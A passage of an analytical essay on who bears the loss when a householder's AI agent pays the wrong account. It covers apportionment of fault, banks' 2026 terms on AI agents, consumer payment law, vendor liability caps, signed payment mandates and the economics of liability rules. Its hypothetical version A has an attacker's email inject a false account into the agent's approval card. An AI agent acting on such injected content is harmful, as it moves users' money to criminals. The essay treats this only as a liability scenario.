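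It also applies to people who use AI. If the builders' merchant sues the householder over an order her agent placed, she cannot defend herself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but she could still argue that an attacker manipulated it or that the vendor was at fault.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The company must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

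According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the Annex III date will generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover the householder's agent, because Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring but not paying bills. The article is also about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and lost money doesn't fit easily into any of these.

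She could still use it as evidence of what careful design requires. If European law requires that an overseer be able to interpret an AI system's output correctly, a card that names the wrong payee is hard to defend as adequate support for oversight. The article also makes it difficult for a vendor to claim that nobody could have expected users to trust the agent too much. But a vendor could also cite the article in its defence. The duty is to help people "remain aware" of automation bias, and a vendor might try to satisfy it with a warning. Awareness of that bias also would not have revealed that the account number was the attacker's.

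### Misleading screens and the Amazon settlement

In version D, the information on the card was accurate, but the vendor's layout put the account details on a further screen. American regulators have taken action against companies over similar design choices.

The FTC, the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive practices, accused Amazon of using confusing and deceptive screens to enrol millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent, and of making it hard to cancel. The FTC relied on its general power over deceptive practices and on a statute about online subscriptions. The parties settled on the fourth day of a jury trial that began on 22 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

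Amazon also agreed to give customers a clear button to decline Prime, which it may no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping". During enrolment it must clearly show the price, the dates of charges, whether the subscription renews automatically and how to cancel. Amazon did not accept that it had broken the law. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) quotes its statement that the company and its executives had always followed the law. A settlement sets no binding precedent for other courts.

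The comparison with version D is still useful because the FTC treated the arrangement of a screen as a possible deception. The settlement requires the important terms to appear during enrolment, when the customer is deciding. The recipient's account is at least as important to a bank transfer as a renewal date is to a subscription. A vendor that puts "Approve" on one screen and the account number behind a link risks a regulator seeing that layout the same way.

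The FTC's case against Amazon also rested on evidence that the company knew about the enrolment problem. The agency found internal documents in which Amazon staff discussed it, including one that called leading consumers to unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". A vendor would create the same kind of evidence against itself if it found in its own tests that few people open the account details and left the layout unchanged.

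The householder cannot sue under the FTC Act herself. She would have to wait for the agency to act, which is more likely if millions of customers are affected than if only one is. Many states have consumer protection statutes that allow private claims. These may suit her better than a negligence claim because they often cover financial loss.

### The deceiver owes the whole amount

The person who told the lie has the weakest defence. In England, a deceiver cannot reduce the damages by proving that the victim was careless.

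The House of Lords settled this in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002), which the Law Gazette's *Banking law* summarises. Oakprime was selling bitumen, and Standard Chartered had promised to pay if the goods were shipped by 25 October 1993 and the right documents arrived in time. The shipment was late. Oakprime's managing director, Arvind Mehra, arranged with the shipowner to backdate the shipping document and then presented it to the bank.

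Standard Chartered knew that some of the documents had arrived after the deadline but paid $1,155,000 anyway. It then tried to recover the money from another bank by falsely saying that all the documents had arrived on time. The other bank refused to pay because the documents contained further errors that Standard Chartered had missed.

Lord Hoffmann accepted that Standard Chartered had been careless, but held that the victim's carelessness is no defence to deceit. The bank would not have paid if it had known about the false date. It also paid because it foolishly believed it could recover the money, but *Fraudulent Misrepresentation by Company Director* quotes Lord Hoffmann as saying, "The law simply ignores the other reasons why he paid."

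If the householder finds the attacker in version A, he therefore owes her the full 10,000, even if she approved the payment while watching television. In version B, the builder cannot argue that she should have looked at the roof before paying. Because he finished part of the work, her damages would depend on the difference between what she paid for and what she received.

The Lords also held Mehra personally liable, although he had acted for his company. So in version B, if the builder trades through a company that has since gone bankrupt, the householder can still sue the man who wrote "roof finished".

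The attacker in version A is much harder to reach. A judgment for 10,000 against him is worth nothing if nobody can collect it, so the householder needs to know how much of the attacker's share the vendor has to pay.

### Dividing the 10,000

Suppose the attacker has disappeared and a court accepts the householder's claim against the vendor in version A, despite the difficulty over economic loss. The court assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the vendor and 15% to the householder, perhaps because she ignored a note saying that the builder had changed banks.

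Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. The vendor therefore pays 2,500, and the householder bears her own 1,500 and the attacker's 6,000.

Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole recoverable loss from either wrongdoer. If she collects from the vendor, the court deducts her 15% share and the vendor pays the remaining 8,500. The vendor may claim 6,000 back from the attacker, so the vendor now bears that loss if nobody finds the attacker.

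A compromise is to divide the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. The vendor and the householder were at fault in the ratio of 25 to 15, so the vendor bears 25/40 of the loss, or 6,250, and the householder bears 3,750.

The choice of rule also determines how the vendor's payment changes when a jury assigns more of the fault to the attacker. Suppose another jury assigns 90% to the attacker and divides the remaining 10% between the vendor and the householder in the same ratio as before. The table shows what the vendor would pay.

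| Rule | Attacker 60%, vendor 25%, user 15% | Attacker 90%, vendor 6.25%, user 3.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | 2,500 | 625 |
| The others divide the missing share | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| Joint and several, reduced for the user's fault | 8,500 | 9,625 |

The vendor did the same thing in both columns. Under several liability, it pays 1,875 less because the jury assigned more fault to someone else. Under joint and several liability, it pays 1,125 more because the householder's percentage of fault is smaller. The vendor pays the same amount in both columns only under the compromise.

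Version C has no attacker, so if the vendor and the householder were at fault in the same 25 to 15 ratio, the vendor would pay 6,250 under any of the three rules. A householder who does not know whether an attack or an error misdirected her money therefore cannot know what her claim is worth. Where several liability applies, the vendor has a reason to argue that there was an attack, and it may hold the only records that could disprove this.

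### Should a careless company pay for a crime?

American states disagree about whether to compare a careless defendant's fault with a deliberate wrongdoer's. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, found that most courts that had considered the question refused to make the comparison, while a growing minority allowed it.

She describes *Brandon v. County of Richardson* (2001), a Nebraska case. Two men raped Brandon, who reported them to the county sheriff. The sheriff made no effort to arrest them, and within a week they murdered Brandon. The trial judge found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the $80,000 in non-economic damages to the murderers and 1% to Brandon. The county owed $17,360.97, including a small sum for economic loss. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed that division because the state's law did not allow courts to divide damages between negligent and intentional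 wrongdoers. It also overturned the 1% reduction for Brandon's share of the fault.

The result is different in Utah. In *Graves v. North E. Servs., Inc* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court held that employers owed a duty of care in hiring, training and supervising their staff, but that juries include intentional wrongs when they divide fault. Since Utah generally limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault, an employer there can owe very little when an employee commits a serious crime.

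The volume on apportioning liability in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* leaves the choice between joint and several liability to the states. Section 14 makes an exception for a party whose fault was failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of a crime or other intentional wrong. That party must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The vendor would therefore owe 8,500, its own 25% plus the attacker's 60%, even in a state where defendants normally pay only their own shares.

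One objection is that this is unfair to the vendor, which was 25% at fault and stole nothing but pays 3.4 times its share because the thief got away. Courts that compare the two kinds of fault often appeal to "fair shares". The objection is strongest when the vendor's mistake was minor, because a vendor with 5% of the fault would also owe 8,500 if the attacker had 80%.

The vendor's duty was to guard against this very crime. If the criminal's guilt reduces the vendor's share, the vendor pays least for failing to guard against the worst crimes. Bublick warns that dividing damages in this way may "effectively repeal" the duties that states meant to create. If the vendor does not bear the attacker's 6,000, the householder does, even though she was less at fault than the vendor.

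This answer seems right for version A, provided that the vendor was more than trivially careless. The vendor sold an agent that reads strangers' messages and can move money, and it offered the approval card as protection. The compromise is more attractive when the vendor and the householder made comparable mistakes, because it leaves neither with all of the attacker's share.

The volume containing section 14 covers only injury and damage to physical property, so a court would have to apply the section to stolen money by analogy. Section 14 also requires that the vendor failed to protect her from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong. That fits a vendor who left its agent open to prompt injection. It fits version D less well, because the main danger of hiding the account details is that customers will miss ordinary mistakes. If an attacker benefited from that layout, a court might decide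 that section 14 does not apply, and in a state with several liability the vendor would pay only 2,500.

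## Contract terms and signed records

These calculations assume that no contract has already settled who pays. But the householder's bank and the vendor each wrote their terms before anything went wrong. In the autumn of 2026, several large American banks changed their terms to deal with AI agents.

### The banks' new terms

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America announced in October that customers are responsible for what outside AI agents do in their accounts. Citi, PNC and Citizens followed in November, according to Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. The banks say they will not reverse payments that an automated assistant started, even mistaken ones. Citi's new terms also make customers responsible for what hackers do if an outside tool leaks the customer's login or is itself hacked.

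Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes changes that took effect on 24 November. Under the changes, requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". In version A, the bank could use that wording to treat the attacker's payment as the householder's own instruction, whatever she had read on the approval card.

The banks have given several reasons for restricting AI agents. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers "to understand the risks associated with sharing banking credentials". Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account until the bank has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants to avoid cases where customers cannot trace money that an agent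 has moved. According to Albu, American lenders also have a commercial concern, and have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

Citi exempts its own AI agents, so customers can use them without taking on the added liability. The exemption is partly justified, because Citi can test and restrict its own agents but not third-party ones. But it also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's agent over a competitor's, even if the competitor's is safer.

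Other banks' terms make customers partly responsible for the bank's own tools. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for checking that what its assistant, Erica, displays matches their request. Erica picks its replies from a fixed set and does not use a language model, so it is less likely than most agents to invent a description. The householder could still approve a wrong payment if Erica misunderstood her request and she did not notice.

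### What a bank cannot contract out of

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Act (15 U.S.C. 1693l). An agreement may give the consumer more protection than the Act does, and she may give up a claim when she settles a dispute.

The new terms therefore cannot shift the loss to the householder if the payment was unauthorised under the Act. Suppose an attacker initiated the $10,000 transfer and she reported it promptly. She would bear at most $50, and a clause making her bear the other $9,950 would be void. If she authorised the payment, she bears the loss even without the clause.

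The clause matters most when she and the bank disagree about whether she authorised the payment. The bank could argue that by accepting its terms she gave her agent actual authority for everything it sends. But accepting a bank's terms is not the same as telling an agent to pay a thief. If a bank could define authority that broadly, it could avoid the ban on waivers by calling every theft authorised. A court should decide whether the payment was authorised under the Act before it considers the clause.

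Citi's clause on hacked tools looks especially weak. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already treats transfers as unauthorised when a fraudster has stolen the consumer's details from a merchant or lender, and the same reasoning seems to apply when the hacked company supplies an AI agent.

Bank of America's terms for Erica have a similar problem. They treat voice transactions as authorised "even if another voice or person initiated or completed them". If a burglar used a customer's unlocked phone to tell Erica to pay him, the Act would treat the payment as unauthorised, and the clause could not change that. In other respects the agreement is more generous than the Act. A customer who reports an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement bears none of the loss, not even the $50.

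A void clause can still save a bank money, because a customer who reads that she is responsible may never ask for a refund. If she sues under the Act and wins, she can recover her loss, plus $100 to $1,000 and reasonable lawyers' fees. Few people could afford to sue a bank over $10,000 if they couldn't recover those fees.

Regulators have begun to examine the terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that they were asking whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported the next day that California was examining major banks on the same point. Regulators can review a term's fairness before any customer disputes a payment, and they can address a clause that deters people from complaining.

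The bookkeeper's firm cannot use section 1693l, because the Act protects only consumers. Bank of America has its small business customers accept that its security procedures are commercially reasonable, and agree to be bound by instructions that follow them, "whether authorized or unauthorized". Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, however, a judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, and the parties generally cannot change the Code's rules on unauthorised orders by agreement. The firm can therefore still argue that the procedure was inadequate, as the construction company did in *Patco*.

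### What vendors promise

The vendor's terms may matter more than the bank's, because no statute like the Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets a minimum for what a vendor owes. OpenAI's American consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's terms used the same $100 figure but counted only six months of payments. They also made users responsible for the actions its model took for them, and warned that those actions might not turn out as intended.

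Suppose the householder pays $20 a month. She could recover at most $240 under the twelve-month formula and $120 under the six-month formula. If a court found that the vendor owed her $8,500 under joint and several liability, the cap would cut this to $240 or less, so how the court divided the fault would hardly affect what she could recover from the vendor.

Both companies gave business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's loss or legal costs. It applied mainly when a third party claimed that the service infringed its copyright or other intellectual property, so it does not help the bookkeeper's firm when its agent pays the wrong account. A contract can also require the customer to indemnify the company. Bank of America requires customers to cover the bank's losses from their "use, misuse, errors, or inability to use" its online services, except where the agreement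 provides otherwise.

### Limits on unfair terms

Courts do not enforce every cap on liability. In Britain, under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. The Act also requires a business to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and the business cannot exclude that duty or limit its liability to less than the price of the service. EU law uses a very similar test of fairness.

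The vendor can defend a $240 liability cap by saying that it charges $20 a month and cannot know whether a customer will move $50 or $50,000. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts letters but less persuasive for an agent sold as able to pay bills, particularly if the vendor told customers that the approval card would protect them.

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 gives the British firm narrower protection. A vendor that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability for negligence only if the limit is reasonable. The court considers what the parties knew when they made the contract, their bargaining power, and whether the vendor could have insured against the loss. A firm that negotiated a lower price in return for a cap on liability will probably have to accept the cap.

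American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, roughly one that is extremely one-sided and that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate. They do this less readily than British courts apply the fairness test. California's Civil Code bars contracts that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that the same rule applies to a cap on damages. English law does not let a party exclude liability for its own fraud either. So if the vendor knew for months that its approval cards were false, the householder has another reason to sue in deceit, because the cap should not apply.

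### A company that accepts the risk

Unlike the banks, American Express offers protection for purchases that AI agents make. The law allows this because it restricts only terms that reduce consumers' protection.

A card company's promise to cover agents' mistakes is most useful when the merchant has done nothing wrong. Suppose a householder asks for 100 roof tiles, but her agent orders 1,000 and the merchant delivers them. The usual right to dispute a card charge may not help her, because the merchant delivered what the agent ordered. If the card company has made this promise, she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The promise would not help her if the agent had paid by bank transfer.

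A card company that makes this promise has to know what the customer asked for. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed her mind about buying 1,000 tiles. Banks have the same problem, because they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS reports that panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software.

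### Signing the request, the limits and the purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, is designed to provide that evidence. It uses signed records called mandates, which the customer, the merchant and the payment companies can each check.

Suppose the householder tells her agent to buy roof tiles for no more than 10,000 while she is at work. The agent writes out its understanding of the request, with limits such as which merchants it may use and when the permission expires. She reads this and signs it on her device, which creates an "intent mandate". When the agent finds suitable tiles, the merchant signs a list of the goods and the price. If she is available, she approves that list, and her signature makes it proof of what she agreed to buy. Otherwise, the purchase must fit the limits she signed earlier. The card network and her bank also receive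 a "payment mandate", a record that an agent was involved.

Her device computes the signature by reducing the text to a short code, called a hash, and processing it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the text has not changed since. The check fails if somebody changes 10,000 to 10,001.

### What the record proves

A valid signature proves that the user's key signed a particular text. If the device required her fingerprint first, the signature is also good evidence that she approved that text herself. Neither she nor the merchant can later substitute a different version.

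A user's signature does not prove that the text she signed was true. Under the first version of the protocol, the agent writes the description of her request and she confirms it. If the agent has already read the attacker's email, the limits she signs may include the attacker's account.

The table assumes that the signed record includes both the words on the card and the account number. The householder's transfer did not use AP2, but a vendor could keep a similar record for any payment.

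| Version | What the record could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A | She approved the builder's name together with the attacker's account number | Who supplied the number, and whether she could have known it was wrong |
| B | She approved a last instalment for a finished roof | Whether the roof was finished |
| C | The card named the builder, but the account belonged to the scaffolding firm | Whether the vendor was careless |
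| D | The account number was part of what she signed | Whether she had to open a further screen to see it |

The record helps her in version C because it preserves the mismatch she has to prove. In version D it could mislead a court, because a list of signed data may look complete even if half of it was behind a link. The vendor should therefore also keep the screen layout.

A better record can also weaken her case. If her signature covers the account number as well as the description, she can no longer argue that she never signed the bank's instruction.

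A signed record does not determine who should pay. In Britain, a customer can use her signed approval of a false description to help show that a fraudster deceived her into making the payment, which she must show to get a refund. In the United States, the bank could use the same document to argue that she initiated the payment herself and is not entitled to a refund.

### Who has to produce it

An American bank must prove that a consumer authorised a transfer, so a missing record of her approval should count against the bank. But if she sues the vendor for negligence, she must prove that the card was false, and a missing record counts against her unless the court draws an inference against the vendor for failing to keep one.

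Banks have tried to improve their position by contract. Under the March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), the bank's records of a customer's instructions, "in the absence of manifest error, will be binding and conclusive". This clause may matter less than it seems, because the householder's complaint is about the words on her screen, and the bank's records probably do not include them if another company supplied the agent. She does not deny that the bank received the attacker's account number.

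The version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions* from before the November changes goes further. It allows Citi to treat any instruction sent with a valid login "as if the instructions had been made in writing and signed by you". It also makes Citi's records conclusive about any access or action unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary". Using that clause to avoid proving that a consumer had authorised a payment would conflict with section 1693l, since the burden of proof is one of the consumer's protections. The consumer could also offer the vendor's record of the false card as the contrary evidence.

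British customers have clearer protection. Under the Payment Services Regulations, a bank's record that someone used a customer's login or card is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. The Consumer Rights Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that unduly restrict the evidence available to a consumer or make her prove something the other side should have to prove.

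American customers may have to obtain the evidence in arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. Bank of America added an arbitration clause to its online banking agreement in May, over the objections of consumer groups in NCLC's *Bank of America Adoption of Forced Arbitration Provisions* (2026). Customers can opt out within 60 days, but Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) criticised that limit and warned that customers would struggle to obtain the evidence they need. Wells Fargo tells customers in its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that in arbitration "there may be less discovery and appellate review than in court". Discovery is the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant documents.

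If her dispute is with the bank, the most important document may belong to the vendor, which is not a party to the arbitration. US federal law lets arbitrators summon an outsider to a hearing and require it to bring documents, but courts disagree about whether arbitrators can order it to hand over documents before the hearing. In Britain and the EU, she can ask the vendor for the personal data it holds about her, which should include at least some record of what the agent showed her. The vendor normally has a month to reply, and by then the money may be gone and the bank may have rejected her claim. She would be better off if the vendor's software sent her a signed copy of each card as soon as she approved it.

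## What each rule gives people reason to do

A rule about who bears the householder's 10,000 loss also affects how people handle later payments. A vendor that expects to pay for false approval cards has a reason to prevent them, and a user who expects to pay has a reason to check before approving. Economists therefore judge a liability rule by its total cost to everyone, including both the losses that still happen and the cost of prevention.

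### Which precautions are worth taking

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone on board with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under this test, the Hand formula, it is careless to omit a precaution whose burden is less than the expected loss it would prevent. The court reduced the owner's damages for the lost barge, so the formula can count against a victim as well as a defendant.

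Suppose one approval in 2,000 involves a deception that costs 10,000, an average loss of 5 per approval. If a check takes 0.50 worth of the user's time and catches 40% of deceptions, it saves an average of 2 per approval, and skipping it is careless. But if the vendor already stops 80% of deceptions, the same check saves only 0.40, less than the user's time is worth, and a sensible person would skip it. Whether the user was careless can therefore depend on what the vendor had done.

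Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, proposed the less demanding question of which party could have avoided the harm most cheaply. If that party, the least-cost avoider, has to pay for the harm, it can decide for itself which precautions are worth buying. Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* applies the idea to online fraud and adds that the party best able to prevent a loss need not be the one most responsible for it.

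Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied similar reasoning to consumer payments in 1987. According to Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*, they relied on the principles that a rule should spread losses among many people, reduce the number of losses, and be cheap to apply. If only the bank can reduce a loss, they would make the bank bear it. If the customer can help too, they would divide the loss by a fixed rule that sets a low limit on the customer's share, regardless of who was careless. The American limit of $50 on a customer's loss from a promptly reported theft works in much the same way.

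### A month of approvals

An invented example shows how the choice of rule changes the total cost. A vendor's users give 10,000 approvals a month. Five are based on false descriptions, and each of those five causes a loss of 10,000. Careful checking would take users time worth 5,000 in total and catch 40% of the deceptions. The vendor could spend 3,000 a month on a safeguard that stops 80% of them, perhaps by holding payments to new accounts until the bank confirms the account holder's name. With both precautions, users would catch 40% of the deceptions the safeguard misses.

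| Precautions | Their cost | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Users check | 5,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| Vendor's safeguard | 3,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Both | 8,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |

The safeguard alone is the cheapest arrangement. Adding checks to it costs users 5,000 and saves only 4,000.

If users bear every loss, they have good reason to check, but the vendor saves nothing by installing the safeguard. The total cost for the month is 35,000. The vendor could charge more for a safer agent if users could tell which agents were safe, but they cannot. *The Economics of Information Security*, by Anderson and Moore, compares software to the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where half the cars are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, but buyers cannot tell them apart. Nobody will sell a good car for the average price of $1,500, so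 soon only the bad ones are for sale.

Under strict liability, the vendor bears every loss, so it installs the safeguard, users stop checking, and the total cost is 13,000 a month. A negligence rule, under which the vendor pays only if it left out a worthwhile safeguard, produces the same total because the vendor installs the safeguard to avoid liability. One deception a month still succeeds under either rule. Under strict liability, the vendor pays the 10,000 loss and can recover it by charging 1 more per approval. Under negligence, the deceived user bears the loss and may spend more arguing that the vendor was careless.

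A court could instead make the vendor pay only if the user had checked. If users start checking everything, the month costs 14,000. If they keep approving actions without checking, the vendor never pays and has no reason to install the safeguard, so the month costs 50,000.

Bearing even part of the loss can give the vendor a reason to add the safeguard. If it bore a tenth, it would pay 5,000 a month without the safeguard and 4,000 with it, including the safeguard's cost. But if its contract capped liability at 240 per customer, as the terms of a $20-a-month subscription might, it would pay at most 1,200 a month for five losses, which is less than the safeguard costs. The cap would remove the vendor's reason to protect its customers, so it would harm even those who never have a dispute.

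A small fixed share does not give users much reason to check either. Checking prevents two losses a month when there is no safeguard, so with a £100 excess it would save users £200 and cost them £5,000. Checking would save them money overall only if their share of each loss exceeded £2,500. A small excess may still discourage trivial claims.

### When users can prevent the loss more cheaply

Now suppose all five deceptions are like version B, in which the builder lies about the roof. Checking still costs 5,000 but catches 80% of the lies, because users can look at the roof. The vendor's safeguard still costs 3,000 but stops only 10%. The total is 15,000 with checking alone, 48,000 with the safeguard alone, and 17,000 with both.

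The table shows the monthly total under each rule. The middle column uses the original figures but assumes that users click without checking, whatever the rule.

| Rule | Original figures | Users never check | Lies about the roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear every loss | 35,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Vendor bears every loss | 13,000 | 13,000 | 48,000 |
| Vendor pays if it omitted a worthwhile safeguard | 13,000 | 13,000 | 15,000 |
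| Vendor pays only if the user checked | 14,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Bank refunds everything, recovers nothing and takes no precautions | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Making the vendor pay for every loss works badly when the lie is about a user's roof, because users stop checking their roofs and the vendor cannot do it for them. The negligence rule does well in every column, but only if the judge knows what each precaution costs and how many losses it prevents. In a real case, the vendor would hold most of that evidence.

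### Cash machines in Britain and America

Cash machines offer a rough test of the theory, because British and American banks used similar technology under different rules. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was cheating. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that British banks usually told customers they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

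In one case, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. When she complained, the bank did not believe her. It discovered the thief only because he confessed. An engineer at a Scottish bank fitted a cash machine with a small computer that recorded customers' PINs, then made copies of their cards. That bank also dismissed its customers' complaints.

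Anderson and Moore write that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud". They suggest this was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became careless. The banks also lost a source of information, since a complaint is often the first sign of a theft.

The extra spending may also have been meant to protect British banks in disputes with customers. Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security*, found that British banks bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. He concluded that the hardware's real function was "due diligence rather than security", because a British bank could point to it when a customer disputed a withdrawal. British bankers also feared that a refund rule would bring a huge number of false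 claims, but in America such claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

This evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. Anderson and Moore give no fraud figures for the two countries and say only that the cause "appears to have been" moral hazard. Banks in two countries can differ in many other ways. Anderson was also advising customers who were suing British banks. The explanation came after the observation. Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* (2012) that the contrast puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard in 2000. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because they show how a bank that blames its customers can miss thefts by its own staff.

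### Scams that banks do not pay for

Moore sorted the frauds reported to the FBI by whether banks and other intermediaries usually bear the loss. In 2023, people reported losses of $628 million from frauds where intermediaries usually pay and $11.5 billion from frauds where victims usually do. Phishing, for which banks usually pay, produced almost 299,000 reports but losses of $18.7 million.

The difference is large, but the two groups contain different kinds of crime. An investment scam can take someone's life savings, while a stolen card has a spending limit. Victims whose banks refund them may also not report their losses to the FBI. Liability alone can't explain why reported investment losses tripled between 2021 and 2023, because victims usually bore those losses throughout that period. Moore attributes the increase to criminals moving to frauds that banks have less reason to fight.

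He also describes falling for a scam. A stranger asked him for $789.99 through PayPal. He and his wife shared the account and confirmed such requests by text. She texted to ask whether he had seen the request, and he misread this as confirmation that it was hers. When he disputed the payment, PayPal closed the case within 18 minutes because he had made the payment himself. The payment took more than another day to clear, but PayPal's first messages did not tell him to contact his bank, and by the time a PayPal employee did, it was too late. PayPal had little financial reason to help him quickly.

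### Chip cards and the merchants without terminals

From October 2015, American card networks made merchants bear the loss from a counterfeit card if the customer's real card had a chip and the merchant had no terminal to read it. Before then, the bank that issued the card usually paid. Merchants had become the party able to prevent this fraud at the lowest cost, because a chip offers little protection if the merchant can only swipe the card.

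Merchants bought the terminals. In a briefing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, the economist Fumiko Hayashi reports that the share of in-person card payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. Some merchants might have upgraded anyway, but such a rapid change after the deadline suggests that the new rule mattered.

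Fraud did not fall as reliably. On debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud was 90 cents per $1,000 of in-person payments in 2015 and 91 cents in 2021. On networks that traditionally required a PIN, it fell from 32 cents to 17. Criminals could still damage a counterfeit card's chip and use its magnetic stripe. American credit cards and many debit cards also worked without a PIN, which made stolen cards easier to use.

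The rule changed who paid. By 2021, merchants on networks like Visa and Mastercard were losing 79 cents per $1,000 to in-person fraud, while card issuers lost 43 cents. An earlier Kansas City Fed study found that merchants' loss rate on in-person signature payments rose sixfold after the change. Fraud on magnetic-stripe payments had not become more common, so the study attributed merchants' higher losses on them mainly to the new rule.

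In other countries, chip cards had pushed criminals towards online fraud. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no similar surge in America, where online debit fraud was already rising before 2015 and continued to rise gradually. She suggests that criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still easy, and that American merchants already had better online defences than merchants in other countries had when those countries adopted chips.

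Cooper and Zywicki warn against treating lower fraud as the only goal. They argue that chips were worth their cost but compulsory PINs probably would not have been. The Hand formula also implies that a country with more card fraud may have made the better choice, if preventing that fraud would have cost more than the fraud itself.

### Securing the customer's device

Banks have also changed how customers prove who they are. Some early British online banking contracts made customers liable for every payment the bank said had been made with their password. Over time, banks added handheld card readers, text message codes, and phone apps that display the payment before the customer confirms it.

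These measures made stolen passwords less useful, and they fit Moore's argument that banks invest against frauds they have to pay for. But regulators also required stronger checks, and customers expected them, so it is hard to say how much was due to liability. Criminals adapted by persuading customers to send the money themselves. A secure phone gives little protection against a manipulated agent, because the genuine user confirms the payment on her own device and the attacker does not need to steal the phone or the password.

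### Approval prompts as a shield

If a user's approval protects the vendor from liability, the vendor has a reason to ask for approval more often. Anderson describes software companies that made clients sign off on every small change to a specification, largely to make it harder for the clients to sue. A vendor can add approval prompts even more easily than those companies could collect sign-offs.

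Suppose the vendor in the original example splits each approval into two, so users see 20,000 prompts a month and checking them all costs 10,000. Even if users still catch 40% of the deceptions, the total cost rises from 35,000 to 40,000. They will probably catch fewer, because people pay less attention to prompts they see often. A court that treats every click as evidence of informed consent gives vendors a reason to ask for more approvals, even if users don't read them.

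Card networks have created the opposite problem, where a useful check exposes the company that runs it to more liability. In their online verification systems, the shopper enters a password or code, and a successful check moves the fraud loss from the merchant to the card issuer. Douglass explains in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* that issuers therefore had little reason to promote these systems. Similarly, a bank might avoid showing the householder its own confirmation screen if that made the bank liable for what her agent had arranged.

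### Careless users and missing features

Refunds may make users less careful. Douglass thinks card companies' promises of "zero liability" almost certainly add to fraud, at least slightly. He cites a survey in which 37% of Canadians said they did not cover the keypad when entering a PIN, even when they thought someone could see. But the survey does not show whether they would have been more careful if they had to bear the losses themselves.

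Liability does not always make people careful either. American cheque law can make customers bear losses they would have noticed by reading their statements. Facciolo repeats a story from a blog about a man who found in his late mother's account that a pornography website had taken $75 a month for five years without either of his parents noticing. Facciolo also cites Ronald Mann's argument that customers with full protection still have reasons to be careful, because reversing a charge is a nuisance and they may doubt that the bank will pay. Having to wait for a 10,000 refund would be an even stronger reason to be careful.

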